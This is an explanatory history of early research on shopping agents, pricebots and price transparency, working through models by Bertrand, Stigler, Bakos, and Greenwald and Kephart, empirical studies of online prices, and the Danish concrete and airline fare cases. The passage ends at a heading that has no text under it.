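# The origins of research on algorithmic collusion, from shopbots to learning pricing agents

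## Price competition, tacit collusion and the first shopping agents

Algorithmic collusion is the use of pricing software that keeps prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the firms that use it. Economists have studied collusion between human sellers since the nineteenth century, but the software is much newer, and the first programs in this history served buyers. In the mid-1990s researchers built shopping agents, or shopbots, which collected and compared sellers' prices to find the lowest one for a buyer. By the late 2010s economists and competition authorities worried that sellers' programs might keep prices high. To judge whether and how the shopbot research led to that worry, we need some price theory, because nearly everyone in the later debate started from the same few results.

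### Two sellers of the same disc

Suppose two online shops sell the same compact disc. Each additional disc costs a shop $9 to supply, which is called the marginal cost. A hundred people a week want the disc, and none will pay more than $15. The shops maximise their joint profit if both charge $15, which is called the monopoly price. Each shop then sells fifty discs a week and makes a profit of $300.

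Now one shop lowers its price to $14.90. If buyers see both prices and care only about price, all hundred buy there, and the shop's profit rises to $590 while its rival earns nothing. The rival has the same reason to cut its price to $14.80, and the two keep undercutting each other until they reach about $9. At that price, a shop would lose money by charging less and sell nothing by charging more. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no one can gain by changing only their own.

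This is Bertrand competition, named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who described the undercutting in 1883 in a review of an 1838 book by the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Magnan de Bornier (1992) re-examines both texts in *The "Cournot-Bertrand Debate"*. In Bertrand's example, two owners of identical mineral springs would both benefit from a common price, but either could attract nearly all the buyers and double his revenue by cutting that price alone. Bertrand concluded that the problem had no solution, since there was "no limit in the downward movement". The textbook equilibrium at marginal cost bears his name but was developed later.

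The argument assumes identical goods, buyers who know every price and shops that can each serve the whole market. It also assumes that the sellers meet only once, which is plainly false of most shops. If the same two shops compete every week, each can charge $15 as long as the other does, and drop to $9 for several weeks if the other undercuts. A shop that undercuts gains $290 once and then loses $300 in every week of low prices, so both shops stay at $15 unless they care little about later weeks. The threat is believable because a shop whose rival charges $9 can do no better than charge $9 itself. Such a rule is called a reward-punishment strategy, and how well it works depends on how patient the sellers are and how fast they notice a cut.

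Cournot had part of this idea in 1838. As Magnan de Bornier recounts, Cournot saw that an owner who departed from the jointly best position would profit briefly and then be "punished for his mistake" when the other owner reacted. But in his model the reactions lead both owners to a less profitable equilibrium and never restore the old price. He concluded that sellers need a formal contract to act like a monopolist. The modern theory adds that each seller expects the punishment and so never cuts its price.

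### Which high prices count as collusion

If the two shopkeepers settle on $15 over the telephone, that is explicit collusion, meaning high prices kept up by an agreement or by communication between sellers. If they keep prices high without either, the collusion is tacit. In the strict sense, tacit collusion also requires that each seller keeps its price high because it expects undercutting to bring punishment.

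Supracompetitive pricing is broader than tacit collusion. It covers any price above the Nash equilibrium of a single round of competition, whatever keeps it there. Both shops may charge $12 because each fears a price war, because neither has ever tried a lower price, or because both use a badly designed program that stopped experimenting too early. Buyers pay the same in each case, but only the fear of a price war makes it tacit collusion in the strict sense. Much of the later dispute over algorithms is about whether researchers have found that fear, or something that works like it, or only supracompetitive prices.

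Competition law targets agreements between sellers. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and the European Union's treaty forbids agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. Both rules require some contact or understanding between the sellers, so a shop that watches its rival's price and decides on its own not to start a price war breaks neither. It is also hard to see what a court could order such a shop to do, other than tell it what to charge. The law therefore generally prohibits explicit collusion but not tacit collusion, even when the effect on buyers is identical. Software that kept prices up without any contact between its owners would fall into this gap.

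### Search costs

Shops in the 1990s could charge more than cost without colluding, because undercutting wins customers only if they find out about the lower price. The economist George Stigler had developed a theory of this problem in *The Economics of Information* (1961), which used the word "search" for canvassing sellers to find the best price. He started from the observation that prices differ even for identical goods. In February 1959, twenty-seven Chevrolet dealers in Chicago quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for the same model after an average amount of haggling.

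In Stigler's example, half the sellers of a good ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller at random expects to pay $2.50. If the buyer visits two, the chance that both ask $3 is one in four, so the expected lowest price is $2.25. A third visit lowers it to about $2.13 and a fourth to about $2.06. Each extra visit saves half as much as the one before, while its cost, which for Stigler was chiefly the buyer's time, stays roughly the same. A sensible buyer stops when the next visit would cost more than it is likely to save. A buyer who values the time for a second visit at 30 cents will not make it, since the expected saving is 25 cents, and sellers asking $3 can stay in business by selling to such buyers.

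Stigler concluded that search saves buyers more when goods are expensive or prices are more spread out. He also found that what buyers learn about prices becomes outdated. The ranking of Chevrolet dealers by price in February 1959 was only weakly related to their ranking in August, and for Ford dealers there was no relation. Buyers do better when they share what they find, because two people who have each canvassed several sellers have together canvassed about twice as many. A dealer content with a small volume of sales can ask a high price and earn more than a competitive return.

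Stigler called the spread of prices "the measure of ignorance in the market", though he granted that it overstates the ignorance, since some dealers charge more because they give more service. Burdett and Judd (1983), in *Equilibrium Price Dispersion*, proved that the spread can last even when all sellers are identical, all buyers are identical and everyone is rational, if a buyer looking for one price has some chance of learning two or more. This matters for the definitions above because, where buyers have to search, the equilibrium price of a single round can itself be above marginal cost. A shop's margin is therefore not by itself evidence of collusion, or even of a supracompetitive price.

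### BargainFinder and Jango

A shopbot lets a shopper check one more seller's price with almost no extra effort. Andersen Consulting put BargainFinder, a shopbot for compact discs, on the web in 1995. Guttman, Moukas and Maes (1998) describe it in *Agent-mediated electronic commerce* as the first shopping agent for online price comparison. The shopper entered a disc's details, and the program requested its price from each of nine online music shops, using the same requests a web browser would send (Guttman, Moukas and Maes, 1998). The shopper got back a table of prices, which did not always include shipping charges. Shoppers sometimes had to visit a shop's own site to find those charges.

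Someone had to write the code for each of BargainFinder's shops by hand. At the University of Washington, Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld (1997), in *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web*, tried to get rid of that labour with a prototype that they named ShopBot. Given nothing but the address of a shop's home page and a general description of the type of product, it worked out how to shop there:

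- It followed links from the home page to find search forms, and threw out forms that asked for things like a name and telephone number.
- It searched for a made-up product, to learn what the shop's "not found" page looked like.
- It searched for several popular products and compared the result pages, stripping away the parts that were always the same.
- In what remained it looked for the layout that most often contained text, a price and the expected product details, and took that to be the shop's format for describing goods.

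This took five to fifteen minutes per shop and had to be repeated only if the shop changed its site. When a shopper asked for a product, ShopBot filled in every shop's search form in parallel, picked out the lines that matched the format it had learned for each shop, and sorted the offers by price, cheapest first.

Doorenbos and colleagues tested ShopBot with seven people who were new to online shopping and had to find the best prices for four pieces of software. The three who used ShopBot took about 13 minutes on average. Two who had only the Netscape browser's search tools took about 58 minutes, and two who also had a list of twelve software shops took nearly two hours. For one program, Hummingbird's eXceed, the ShopBot users found an average price of $373, compared with $610 for the people who had only Netscape's tools. The groups were too small to prove much about averages, and one person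 with the list found a lower price for the finance program Quicken than ShopBot had. The differences in price between shops are stronger evidence. One shop was selling the Netscape Navigator browser for $28.57 and another for $36.95, so the price dispersion Stigler described persisted even where buyers could reach another shop with a click.

Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld founded Netbot to sell the technology as a product called Jango. According to the University of Washington's *Software robot uses UW technology to ease on-line shopping* (1997), a test version was out by June 1997 and covered books, cigars, computer software and hardware, films, music and wine. A search usually took less than a minute and returned reviews and specifications along with prices. Shoppers did not need to know a title; the Puget Sound Business Journal gave "That book by Bill Gates" as an example query. Jango could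 also fill in the order form. Tech Monitor reported that the search company Excite bought Netbot for $35 million in October 1997. Under the merger agreement, which Law Insider reproduces, Excite paid in its own shares.

### Merchants who shut the door

Andersen Consulting had not warned the music shops that BargainFinder was coming, and some of them blocked it. The economist Bradford De Long and the law professor Michael Froomkin counted three of the nine shops refusing its requests in March 1997. In *The Next Economy?* (1997), they found this puzzling, because a shop in a competitive market profits from every sale at its posted price and so ought to welcome a program that sends it customers whenever it is cheapest. Seven other merchants had asked to join, evidently for that reason. Guttman and colleagues describe the shops that asked to join as little-known ones that wanted exposure or were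 ready to compete on price.

Two of the three shops that blocked access said that large numbers of queries from hobbyists cost them too much. The third, CDNow, gave competitive reasons. De Long and Froomkin considered several possibilities for what such reasons might be. The shops might have been overcharging customers who didn't know better. They might have charged more because they offered better service, which a table of prices leaves out. Or they might have been selling a few discs at a loss to draw people in, in which case a program that sent buyers straight to those discs, past everything else in the shop, would have left the shops with the loss and no other sales to make up for it.

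De Long and Froomkin thought that perhaps the most likely reason for shops to block BargainFinder was that customers could browse at one shop and buy at another. CDNow rearranged its pages to suit each customer's past purchases and sent emails about new releases. A customer could discover a disc this way, then use BargainFinder to find a cheaper shop that had spent nothing on helping people choose. Three blocked requests, two of them explained by server costs, are too little evidence to settle which account is right. If the blockers were overcharging, shopbots helped buyers by exposing them. But shopbots threatened something buyers valued if the blockers were paying for help that rivals' customers used for free.

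De Long and Froomkin also saw that blocking could work as a form of collusion. A shopbot that can read only a few shops is not much use, so shops with high margins would all gain if they all blocked it. But each shop would gain even more by letting it in while the others blocked it. If the shops openly agreed to block BargainFinder, they would violate the Sherman Act. If each blocked it merely in the hope that the others would see their long-run interest the same way, nothing would punish a shop that let it in. De Long and Froomkin therefore expected the blockade to fail and price competition to follow, and they reported that shops were already unblocking the program. The reasoning is the same as for the two disc shops, but without the threat of a price war. The possible colluders here were shopkeepers deciding whether to admit a buyer's program, and no software was setting their prices.

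Jango's designers meanwhile made their agent much harder to block. BargainFinder's requests all came from one central site, so a shop could recognise and block them. The original Jango sent its requests from each shopper's own browser, so they looked to the shop like visits from ordinary customers. Guttman and colleagues call this "aggressive interoperability" and remark that it left merchants few options.

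### Kasbah, where the sellers had agents too

BargainFinder and Jango took the prices they found as given. In *Kasbah* (1996), Chavez and Maes of the MIT Media Lab described a marketplace in which programs haggled for both buyers and sellers. A seller created an agent and gave it a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline. The agent started at the desired price and came down to the lowest one by the deadline, following a linear, quadratic or cubic curve that the seller chose. Buying agents raised their offers in the same way.

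In one demonstration, a selling agent offered the ace of spades at 100, with a minimum price of 50 and less than four minutes to sell. Of the two buying agents bidding for it, one started at 50 with a limit of 85, and the other started at 70 with a limit of 110. The selling agent lowered its price to 96, then 91, 87 and 83, while the bids rose slowly. After about a minute and a half, the buying agent with the higher limit bought the card at 79.

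A Kasbah selling agent was a very simple example of what later researchers called a pricebot, a program that sets and changes a seller's price automatically. Its asking price depended on the time and its owner's settings, not on what rival sellers charged. Chavez and Maes stated that the agents used no artificial intelligence or machine learning.

People still took to the agents. On 30 October 1996 the Media Lab gave 171 visitors from industry some objects and play money and let them trade through Kasbah for six hours. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, reports that 510 of the 625 agents made a deal. Owners changed or deleted their agents 6.5 times on average, and the owners, rather than the agents, reacted to news. When somebody spread a false rumour that everyone would get a free watch at the end of the day, people rushed to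 lower what their agents would pay, and the price of watches collapsed.

Chavez and Maes saw fraud as the danger. They wrote that as agents grew more intelligent, some might be malicious and try to cheat honest ones, and the marketplace might need regulator agents to police it. Chavez and colleagues were hopeful about prices, suggesting that markets of this type might come closer to the economist's ideal than existing ones did. They had simplified their agents after finding that users were uneasy about handing a sale to an agent whose behaviour they could not predict, but they planned more sophisticated ones. They wanted agents that would adjust the price to the number of other agents selling the same good, and they had begun to combine microeconomic theory with machine learning so that an agent could eventually strike better deals than its owner, without the owner's intervention.

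## The view that price comparison would push prices down to cost

In the late 1990s many people expected shopbots to change all of retailing. They thought that if every buyer could see every price, the spread of prices that Stigler had measured would close and competition would push prices down to marginal cost. They called this "frictionless" commerce, friction being the cost of finding sellers and comparing their prices. Ellison and Ellison (2004), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, recall that a Lehman Brothers economist estimated in 1999 that online commerce would cut inflation by half a percentage point by 2002.

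### The case for frictionless commerce

Bakos (1997), in *Reducing Buyer Search Costs*, gave this expectation a theoretical basis. When goods differ only in price, search costs protect sellers' margins. An electronic marketplace, which for Bakos included both shopbots and airline reservation systems, would remove that protection. Low enough search costs could set off price wars that "wipe out any excess profits enjoyed by the sellers".

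Most goods differ in more than price, so Bakos also modelled buyers with different tastes. Products lie around a circle with a circumference of 1, and each buyer has an ideal spot on it. A product at distance D from that spot is worth tD less to the buyer than a perfect match. Learning the price and position of one more randomly chosen seller costs the buyer k. If all sellers charge the same price and the buyer's current product is at distance D, the next one is closer with probability 2D and, if closer, is worth tD/2 more on average. The expected gain from another search is therefore tD², before the search cost. The buyer stops searching when this gain is less than k, which happens when D is below √(k/t).

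A seller therefore reaches buyers up to √(k/t) away on either side. If it cuts its price by a small amount δ, it reaches δ/t further on each side, and its sales rise by a fraction δ/√(kt). But it loses δ on every sale it would have made anyway. Bakos assumes many sellers and a production cost of zero, so the gain and loss balance at a price of √(kt). If t is $16 and a search costs $1, sellers charge $4. If a shopbot lowers the cost of a search to one cent, they charge 40 cents. Buyers also get products that suit them better, and they spend less on searching even though they look at more sellers.

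Sellers as a group lose from this, and Bakos expected them to resist. But each seller faces something like a prisoner's dilemma. The first to set up a marketplace can charge buyers for using it, and may earn more from those fees than it loses on its goods. Once several sellers have marketplaces, competition can eliminate the fees and most of the profit on the goods. Part of this had already happened in the airline industry. Between 1980 and 1982, American Airlines earned a gross margin of 40% on its reservation system, Sabre, while its flights yielded as little as 5%.

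DeLong and Froomkin (1999), in *Speculative Microeconomics for Tomorrow's Economy*, updated their earlier argument that a blockade of shopbots would collapse. By then a program called R-U-Sure ran on the shopper's computer, detected visits to shops it recognised, and checked rival shops for a better price. In the arms race between these programs and merchants, they wrote, "the attackers seem to have the advantage, if only because of their numbers". They also saw little hope for merchants in intellectual property law. When the auction site eBay told Auctionwatch, which searched several auction sites at once, that it was infringing eBay's rights, DeLong and Froomkin called the claim to own auction prices bogus. They thought a complaint about trespass or overloaded servers might do better.

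Greenwald and Kephart (1999) wrote in *Shopbots and Pricebots* that unless firms break antitrust law, they "will be hard pressed to prevent their competitors from sponsoring shopbots", and that those that sponsor none will lose sales. On this view, shopbots do not depend on outsiders such as Andersen Consulting, because any shop with low prices has a reason to pay for one.

Sellers could still resist price comparison for a long time if they were few and well organised. Bakos describes how, in 1987, Salomon Brothers led the big American trading firms in opposing a computerised price-quotation system for Eurobonds, which are nearly interchangeable when they have similar credit ratings and interest rates. Dealers kept such systems out of the market until the mid-1990s, despite pressure from regulators. There were far more online shops, and a new one could open at any time.

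### When only some buyers compare prices

Both forecasts leave open what happens while only some buyers use shopbots. Amy Greenwald and Jeffrey Kephart, computer scientists working at IBM, modeled this situation. Each of S sellers can supply a good at cost c, and every buyer values it at v. A share wA of buyers pick a seller at random and buy if the price is no higher than v. The remaining share, wB, use a shopbot and buy from the cheapest seller.

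If every buyer uses the shopbot, competition drives the price down to cost, c, as Bertrand's argument implies. If no buyer does, every seller charges the monopoly price, v. Greenwald and Kephart call the second case tacit collusion, but no seller is passing up a profitable price cut. Buyers would not notice a cut, so the monopoly price is the Nash equilibrium.

For the cases in between, suppose five sellers each have a cost of 50 cents per unit, and 100 buyers each value the good at $1. Of these buyers, 75 use the shopbot and the other 25 divide evenly among the sellers, five to each. If all five sellers charge $1, each sells 20 units and earns $10. A seller that drops its price to 99 cents wins all 75 shopbot users, sells 80 units and earns $39.20. The other sellers then have the same reason to undercut it.

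The undercutting stops before the price reaches cost, because a seller can always earn $2.50 by charging its five random buyers $1. The cheapest seller sells 80 units and earns the same $2.50 at a margin of 3.125 cents, so no seller will go below 53.125 cents. Once one seller is that low, the others do better at $1. The cheap seller should then raise its price to just below theirs, which starts the undercutting again.

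Greenwald and Kephart prove that no fixed set of prices is stable when buyers are mixed in this way. Two sellers cannot share a lowest price below v, because either would gain by cutting its price slightly. A seller that is below v but not the lowest would earn more by raising its price to v, since it serves only random buyers. This leaves one seller below v and the rest at v, and the lower-priced seller then gains by charging more. The sellers cannot all stay at v either, because one could take every shopbot user with a tiny cut.

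### Drawing prices at random

The model does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each seller draws its price at random so that rivals cannot know what to undercut. Let F(p) be the probability that a seller's price is at or below p. A seller that charges p always gets its share of the random buyers, wA/S. It gets the shopbot users only if all S − 1 rivals have drawn higher prices, which happens with probability [1 − F(p)]^(S−1). Its expected profit per buyer in the market is therefore

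(p − c) × { wA/S + wB × [1 − F(p)]^(S−1) }.

A seller will draw at random only if every price it might draw earns the same. At the top price, v, it sells only to random buyers and earns (v − c) × wA/S. Setting the two expressions equal and solving gives

F(p) = 1 − [ (wA / (wB × S)) × (v − p) / (p − c) ]^(1/(S−1)).

The lowest price is the one at which F is zero:

c + wA(v − c) / (wA + wB × S).

For the five sellers above, this comes to 0.5 + 0.125/4 = 0.53125, the same floor as before. The formula puts about 28% of prices below 60 cents and about 19% between 99 cents and $1. Sellers mostly aim for either many sales at a small margin or a few at a large one. Buyers who choose at random pay about 77 cents on average, and shopbot users pay about 58 cents.

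Each seller's expected profit is what it could earn from its random buyers alone at price v. Together the sellers therefore earn wA(v − c) per buyer, and the average price paid is c + wA(v − c). More shopbot users mean a smaller wA, and so lower prices and profits, as the same example shows with different shares of shopbot users:

| Buyers using the shopbot | Lowest price charged | Average price paid | Profit per seller |
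| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 68.8 cents | 87.5 cents | $7.50 |
| 50% | 58.3 cents | 75 cents | $5.00 |
| 75% | 53.1 cents | 62.5 cents | $2.50 |
| 90% | 51.1 cents | 55 cents | $1.00 |

Greenwald and Kephart write that having more sellers also lowers the average price buyers pay. Their formula for that price, c + wA(v − c), does not support this, since it does not include the number of sellers, S. Extra sellers only divide the same total profit into smaller shares.

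Kephart and Greenwald (2001) point out in *Shopbot Economics* that people who do not compare prices make those who do pay more. Shopbot users in the example check every seller but still pay about 8 cents above cost, because the random buyers give each seller a reason to charge more. Together, the two groups pay exactly as much as they would if sellers could charge random buyers $1 and everyone else 50 cents.

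The economist Hal Varian had solved essentially the same problem in 1980, in a model of ordinary shops where some customers know all the prices and others know none. He interpreted the random prices as promotional sales, which let a shop compete for informed customers some of the time and charge the others more on average. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, Varian notes that the shopbot problem has a similar structure and the same solution, but suggests that online the randomness would look like small day-to-day price changes.

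In this equilibrium, each of the five sellers earns $2.50 from 100 buyers without colluding, so only profits above that would need another explanation. Greenwald and Kephart doubted that real pricebots would calculate the equilibrium, since sellers know too little about buyers and rivals. They then simulated simpler pricing rules.

### What happened to prices

Erik Brynjolfsson and Michael Smith made one of the first large comparisons of online and conventional shops in *Frictionless Commerce?* (2000). They gathered more than 8,500 prices for books and compact discs from 41 shops over 15 months. Online prices were 9% to 16% lower, depending on whether they counted taxes, shipping and the cost of a shopping trip. Yet prices for the same title still differed between online shops by an average of 33% for books and 25% for discs. When Brynjolfsson and Smith weighted the shops by popularity, prices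 varied less online than offline, because a few well-known retailers dominated online.

They also found that online shops changed their prices in steps up to 100 times smaller. Varian considers frequent small adjustments similar to what the theory predicts. But these adjustments are weak evidence for the theory, because changing a price on a web page costs almost nothing and any online seller might do it often.

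Comparing online and conventional shops cannot separate the effect of shopbots from other advantages of selling online, such as not paying for a shop floor. Jeffrey Brown and Austan Goolsbee came closer to isolating the effect of price comparison by studying term life insurance, which people bought offline after looking up prices online. Ellison and Ellison report that premiums fell by 12% in 1996, when comparison sites appeared, and by 8% in 1997. They fell mostly for the kinds of customers likely to use the internet, so a general fall in insurance prices is a less likely explanation.

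In *The Impact of Shopbot Use on Prices and Price Dispersion*, Tang, Montgomery and Smith (2007) measured the use of book shopbots directly. They combined browsing records from a panel of more than 20,000 people with 75,765 searches by American customers on the shopbot Dealtime between August 1999 and July 2001. Each search returned offers from 2 to 21 shops. Over the period, the number of panel members visiting a book shopbot each month rose from 11.9% to 25.4% of the number visiting an online bookshop.

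Tang and colleagues then estimated how a book's average listed price changed with shopbot use, controlling for its wholesale price, category, binding, bestseller status and the number of shops offering it. A one percentage point increase in shopbot use was associated with a $0.41 lower price. Prices at the three largest sellers, Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders, also fell as shopbot use grew, but by less than at smaller shops. Tang and colleagues attribute this to loyal customers, who behave much like the random buyers in Greenwald and Kephart's model.

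The estimate is probably better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. Shopbot use grew steadily over those two years, so anything else that was making books cheaper could look like an effect of shopbots. The result held when Tang and colleagues left out bestsellers, December sales or the three big shops, and when they removed the upward trend in shopbot use. But the estimate implies that the full 13.5-point rise in shopbot use lowered prices by about $5.50 on books that cost about $33 on average, which seems like a lot.

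The gap between the highest and lowest prices fits the theory less well. It averaged $19.10 per search, or 57% of the average price. Theory suggests that the gap should first widen and then narrow as shopbot use grows, because prices are equal both when nobody compares them and when everybody does. Brown and Goolsbee found that pattern in life insurance. Tang and colleagues expected it for books too, but the gap mainly narrowed. With eleven sellers, the average in their data, Greenwald and Kephart's model predicts that the gap widens at these levels of shopbot use. The model therefore correctly predicts the fall in average prices but omits something about how booksellers competed, perhaps the rivalry among the big three, since the gap was smaller when more of them offered a book.

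### Sellers who made comparison harder

The forecast was most likely to hold where nearly all customers arrived through a shopbot. Ellison and Ellison studied such a market, Pricewatch, a price search engine popular with people who knew a lot about computer parts. Hundreds of small shops with low overheads sold through it and attracted customers largely by posting low prices. Ellison and Ellison recorded the prices of four kinds of memory module and four kinds of processor every hour for a year, and matched them with sales records from a firm that ran several of the shops.

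Demand for the cheapest memory modules was so sensitive to price that a 1% increase cut the firm's sales by roughly 25% to 40%. Under the standard pricing rule, a shop with only one product would set its margin, as a share of the price, at one divided by that sensitivity, or 2.5% to 4%. A margin that small might not cover the shop's fixed costs, but the average markup on memory modules was about 12%.

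Ellison and Ellison attribute the difference to obfuscation, their term for practices that make price search harder or less damaging to sellers. Shops on Pricewatch listed a low-quality product at a very low price and then tried to sell visitors something better. For example, one shop advertised a bare processor and, once the customer had clicked through, recommended the version with a cooling fan. This worked because customers could not search Pricewatch for a decent module with reasonable shipping and return terms. They used it to find the shops with the lowest headline prices and then looked around a few of them. A low price on the worst module therefore raised a shop's sales of its better ones.

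Obfuscation kept margins up in two ways. Many customers knew only a few of the prices that mattered to them. And a shop that cut its headline price attracted a disproportionate number of people who would buy only the cheapest version, so every shop had less reason to cut prices. Neither effect requires the shops to coordinate. The sales records come from one firm in a market that Ellison and Ellison call very atypical, so the 12% figure is weak evidence about retailing in general. The records do show that prices can stay well above cost even when customers are very sensitive to the prices they see.

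Bakos had seen this possibility in 1997. In his model, free information about prices pushes the price down to cost if there are enough sellers. Free information about products has the opposite effect if prices remain hard to find. Buyers then go straight to the seller whose product suits them best and have little reason to look further, so that seller can charge the monopoly price. Bakos suggested that sellers would do well to promote systems that emphasise products over prices, or to make their prices hard to compare. Airlines already offered several hundred thousand fares at any one time. When American Airlines tried to simplify its fares, other airlines resisted, and American reversed the change within weeks.

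DeLong and Froomkin were therefore largely right that merchants could not keep shopbots out, but this mattered less than they expected because merchants could change what the shopbots found on their sites.

### Why the spread of prices lasted

In 1999, DeLong and Froomkin took roughly the view that the remaining price spread would disappear once everyone had learned to use a shopbot. While browsing, they found price differences of up to 40% on consumer electronics under $200, and they suggested that buyers had not yet worked out how to lower their search costs. In Greenwald and Kephart's model, however, the spread lasts as long as some buyers choose a seller at random, and in mid-2001 about three quarters of online book shoppers still used no book shopbot in a given month.

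It is also doubtful that all buyers would compare prices. If all shops charged the same, nobody would gain by checking, so buyers would stop, and shops could raise their prices again. When Kephart and Greenwald let buyers choose how many price quotes to get, at a fixed cost for each, the market settled into a mix of buyers who got one quote and buyers who got two. When they made extra quotes much cheaper than the first, as a shopbot does, and assumed that some buyers never search, prices and search habits could keep cycling.

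The companies that run shopbots face a similar problem. Ellison and Ellison point out that if a shopbot drove prices down to cost, shops would have no profit to pay it with, and buyers would have no reason to pay it because they could go to any shop. The shopbot can avoid this problem by charging shops a fee for each sale, but shops pass the fee on to buyers, so the price stays above the cost of supplying the good. In a model by Michael Baye and John Morgan, which Tang and colleagues cite, the shopbot earns most when prices in the market differ.

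The evidence supports the forecast that price comparison lowers prices, but not the forecast that it lowers them to cost. Both forecasts were based mainly on how buyers would use published prices, although sellers could read them too and respond to a rival's cut before the rival had gained many customers.

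## The view that visible prices would help sellers coordinate

Some economists thought that making prices visible could keep them high, because a seller has little reason to cut its price if rivals can match the cut at once. The idea predates the web and goes back to work on cartels by George Stigler, whose earlier theory of search explained why identical goods sell at different prices.

### Why secret discounts undo cartels

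In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) assumed that sellers in a market with few firms want to collude, and argued that what they can achieve is limited because price agreements are hard to police. A member that secretly undercuts the agreed price earns more than one that keeps to it, until the others find out and match the lower price. If they find out slowly or only sometimes, the cartel has to keep its price close to the competitive level, where members gain little by cheating.

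A price cut is harder to hide when more customers receive it. If each discounted sale has a 1% chance of being discovered by a rival, a seller that gives a discount to a single big customer will almost certainly go undetected. With 100 customers, the chance that a rival hears of at least one discount is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and with 1,000 customers it is above 99.99%. Stigler remarked that nobody had yet found a way to advertise a price cut to numerous customers without any rival hearing of it. He therefore expected sellers to keep to the agreed price for small retailers while secretly undercutting it for large chain stores.

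When a seller cuts its price only for large buyers, rivals have to infer the cut from the customers they lose. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 will lose 20 or more about one time in twelve by chance. If the same player loses 400 rounds out of 1,000, the die is almost certainly loaded. In one of Stigler's examples, ten sellers share 100 regular customers, each of whom stays with the same supplier 90% of the time. One seller could secretly raise its sales by about half before any rival had grounds for suspicion based on its own losses alone. If the other nine pooled their information, the limit would fall to 29%.

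Sellers cannot reliably learn their rivals' prices by asking customers, since a customer may invent a low offer to get a better one. Governments, however, open sealed bids in public and disclose each bidder's name and price, which Stigler called the ideal instrument for detecting price cuts. He predicted that collusion would work best against buyers who fully and correctly report the prices they are offered. A shopbot's table of prices gives sellers much the same information about ordinary retail sales.

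Stigler considered his evidence fairly favourable to the theory but not strong support for it. Among eight steel products in 1939, those with larger average discounts from the list price also had more widely spread prices. He took this as a sign that sellers cut prices more when they know less about the market, but discounts that only some buyers receive spread prices out regardless of what sellers know.

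### Danish concrete

Danish regulators later tested the prediction by accident. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, studied suppliers of ready-mixed concrete, who posted list prices and then gave customers confidential discounts averaging 25% to 31%. Concrete normally keeps for about two hours in a lorry, so a builder usually has fewer than five plants to choose from. The Danish Competition Council thought builders would get better prices if they knew what each plant charged after discounts. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions and to publish, about once a quarter, each plant's list price, its average price and the average of its five lowest prices.

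Average prices for the two grades rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while general inflation was 1% to 2%. The council released the January 1994 prices on 8 April and the April prices on 5 July. Prices rose most around Aarhus, Denmark's second city, where the published figures covered nearly all the local supply. Between April and July, prices at the four plants serving Aarhus rose by 20% to 25%. At first, individual plants' prices differed from the average by up to 30%. By late 1995 they were within 2% to 4% of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

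Albaek and colleagues considered whether a recovery in construction could explain the price increase. Concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994 but was still below its 1991 level. In 1987 the industry had produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using about 41% of its production capacity and 62% of its delivery capacity, so a capacity shortage in 1994 is unlikely. Wages and energy prices barely changed, and cement became cheaper. Albaek and colleagues concluded that publishing prices had allowed the firms to compete less hard.

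The timing in Aarhus makes this persuasive, but they had no prices from regions without publication, and the council refused to give them its data from before 1994. The figures also cannot show why the discounts disappeared. Each plant may have feared retaliation from its rivals, or it may have stopped giving big discounts because its other customers could now read about them and demand the same. Only the fear of retaliation would make this tacit collusion in the strict sense. The council stopped publishing in December 1996.

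### Airlines and their fare database

The concrete firms learned what their rivals had charged some months earlier, whereas US airlines could show each other fares they had not yet charged anyone. The airlines jointly owned the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which collected fare changes from nearly every domestic airline at least once each working day and sent them to the other airlines and to travel agents' reservation systems. In December 1992 the US government sued the company and eight airlines under the Sherman Act. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994) describes how, according to the government, the airlines used the company's database to negotiate.

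A fare in the database could carry a first ticket date, when it would go on sale, and a last ticket date, when it would end. An airline that wanted higher fares filed them with a first ticket date in the future. Nobody could buy at those fares yet, so the airline lost no sales by proposing them. Another airline could agree by filing the same fares for the same date, or make a counterproposal by filing different ones. The airlines kept postponing the date until they had all agreed, and then raised their fares together. Codes attached to footnotes showed which fares belonged to the same proposal.

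In April 1989, American Airlines offered discounts on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, two of its hubs. Delta responded by offering the discounts on all its flights on that route. American matched this, but with a last ticket date only a few days away, and also filed a version of the discount, to start later, that was limited to two flights. It then filed the same low fares, with the same footnote code and last ticket date, between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs. A Delta pricing employee called this an "obvious retaliation". Delta limited its discounts to two flights, and American withdrew the Dallas–Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. For many travellers, the price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138.

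The Department of Justice identified more than fifty such agreements, covering hundreds of routes. The economist Jonathan Baker estimated for the government that a single agreement had cost passengers at least $11 million on 29 of the 400 routes it affected. All the airlines settled by March 1994 without a trial or an admission, so no court tested these claims. The ticket dates were wrong 54% of the time, and in 28% of cases the fare was still on sale at least fifteen days after it was supposed to end. This would have weakened any argument by the airlines that the dates warned customers of coming changes.

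Human pricing staff chose the fares and used the dates and codes to send messages. The computers stored and sent the fares, and each airline's programs sorted them into daily reports that showed patterns across thousands of routes. Travel agents, who looked at one route at a time, could not have seen these patterns. Because people were using the system to communicate, the government's first charge was explicit collusion conducted through a computer. The second was that the system made it easier to coordinate fares without explicit agreements.

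The settlement banned first ticket dates, restricted last ticket dates and prohibited footnote codes that gave buyers no information. Airlines could still publish their current fares and respond to one another's. The Department of Justice accepted that some coordination was inevitable because many routes had few airlines and airlines had to publish their fares widely.

### Early warnings about online shops

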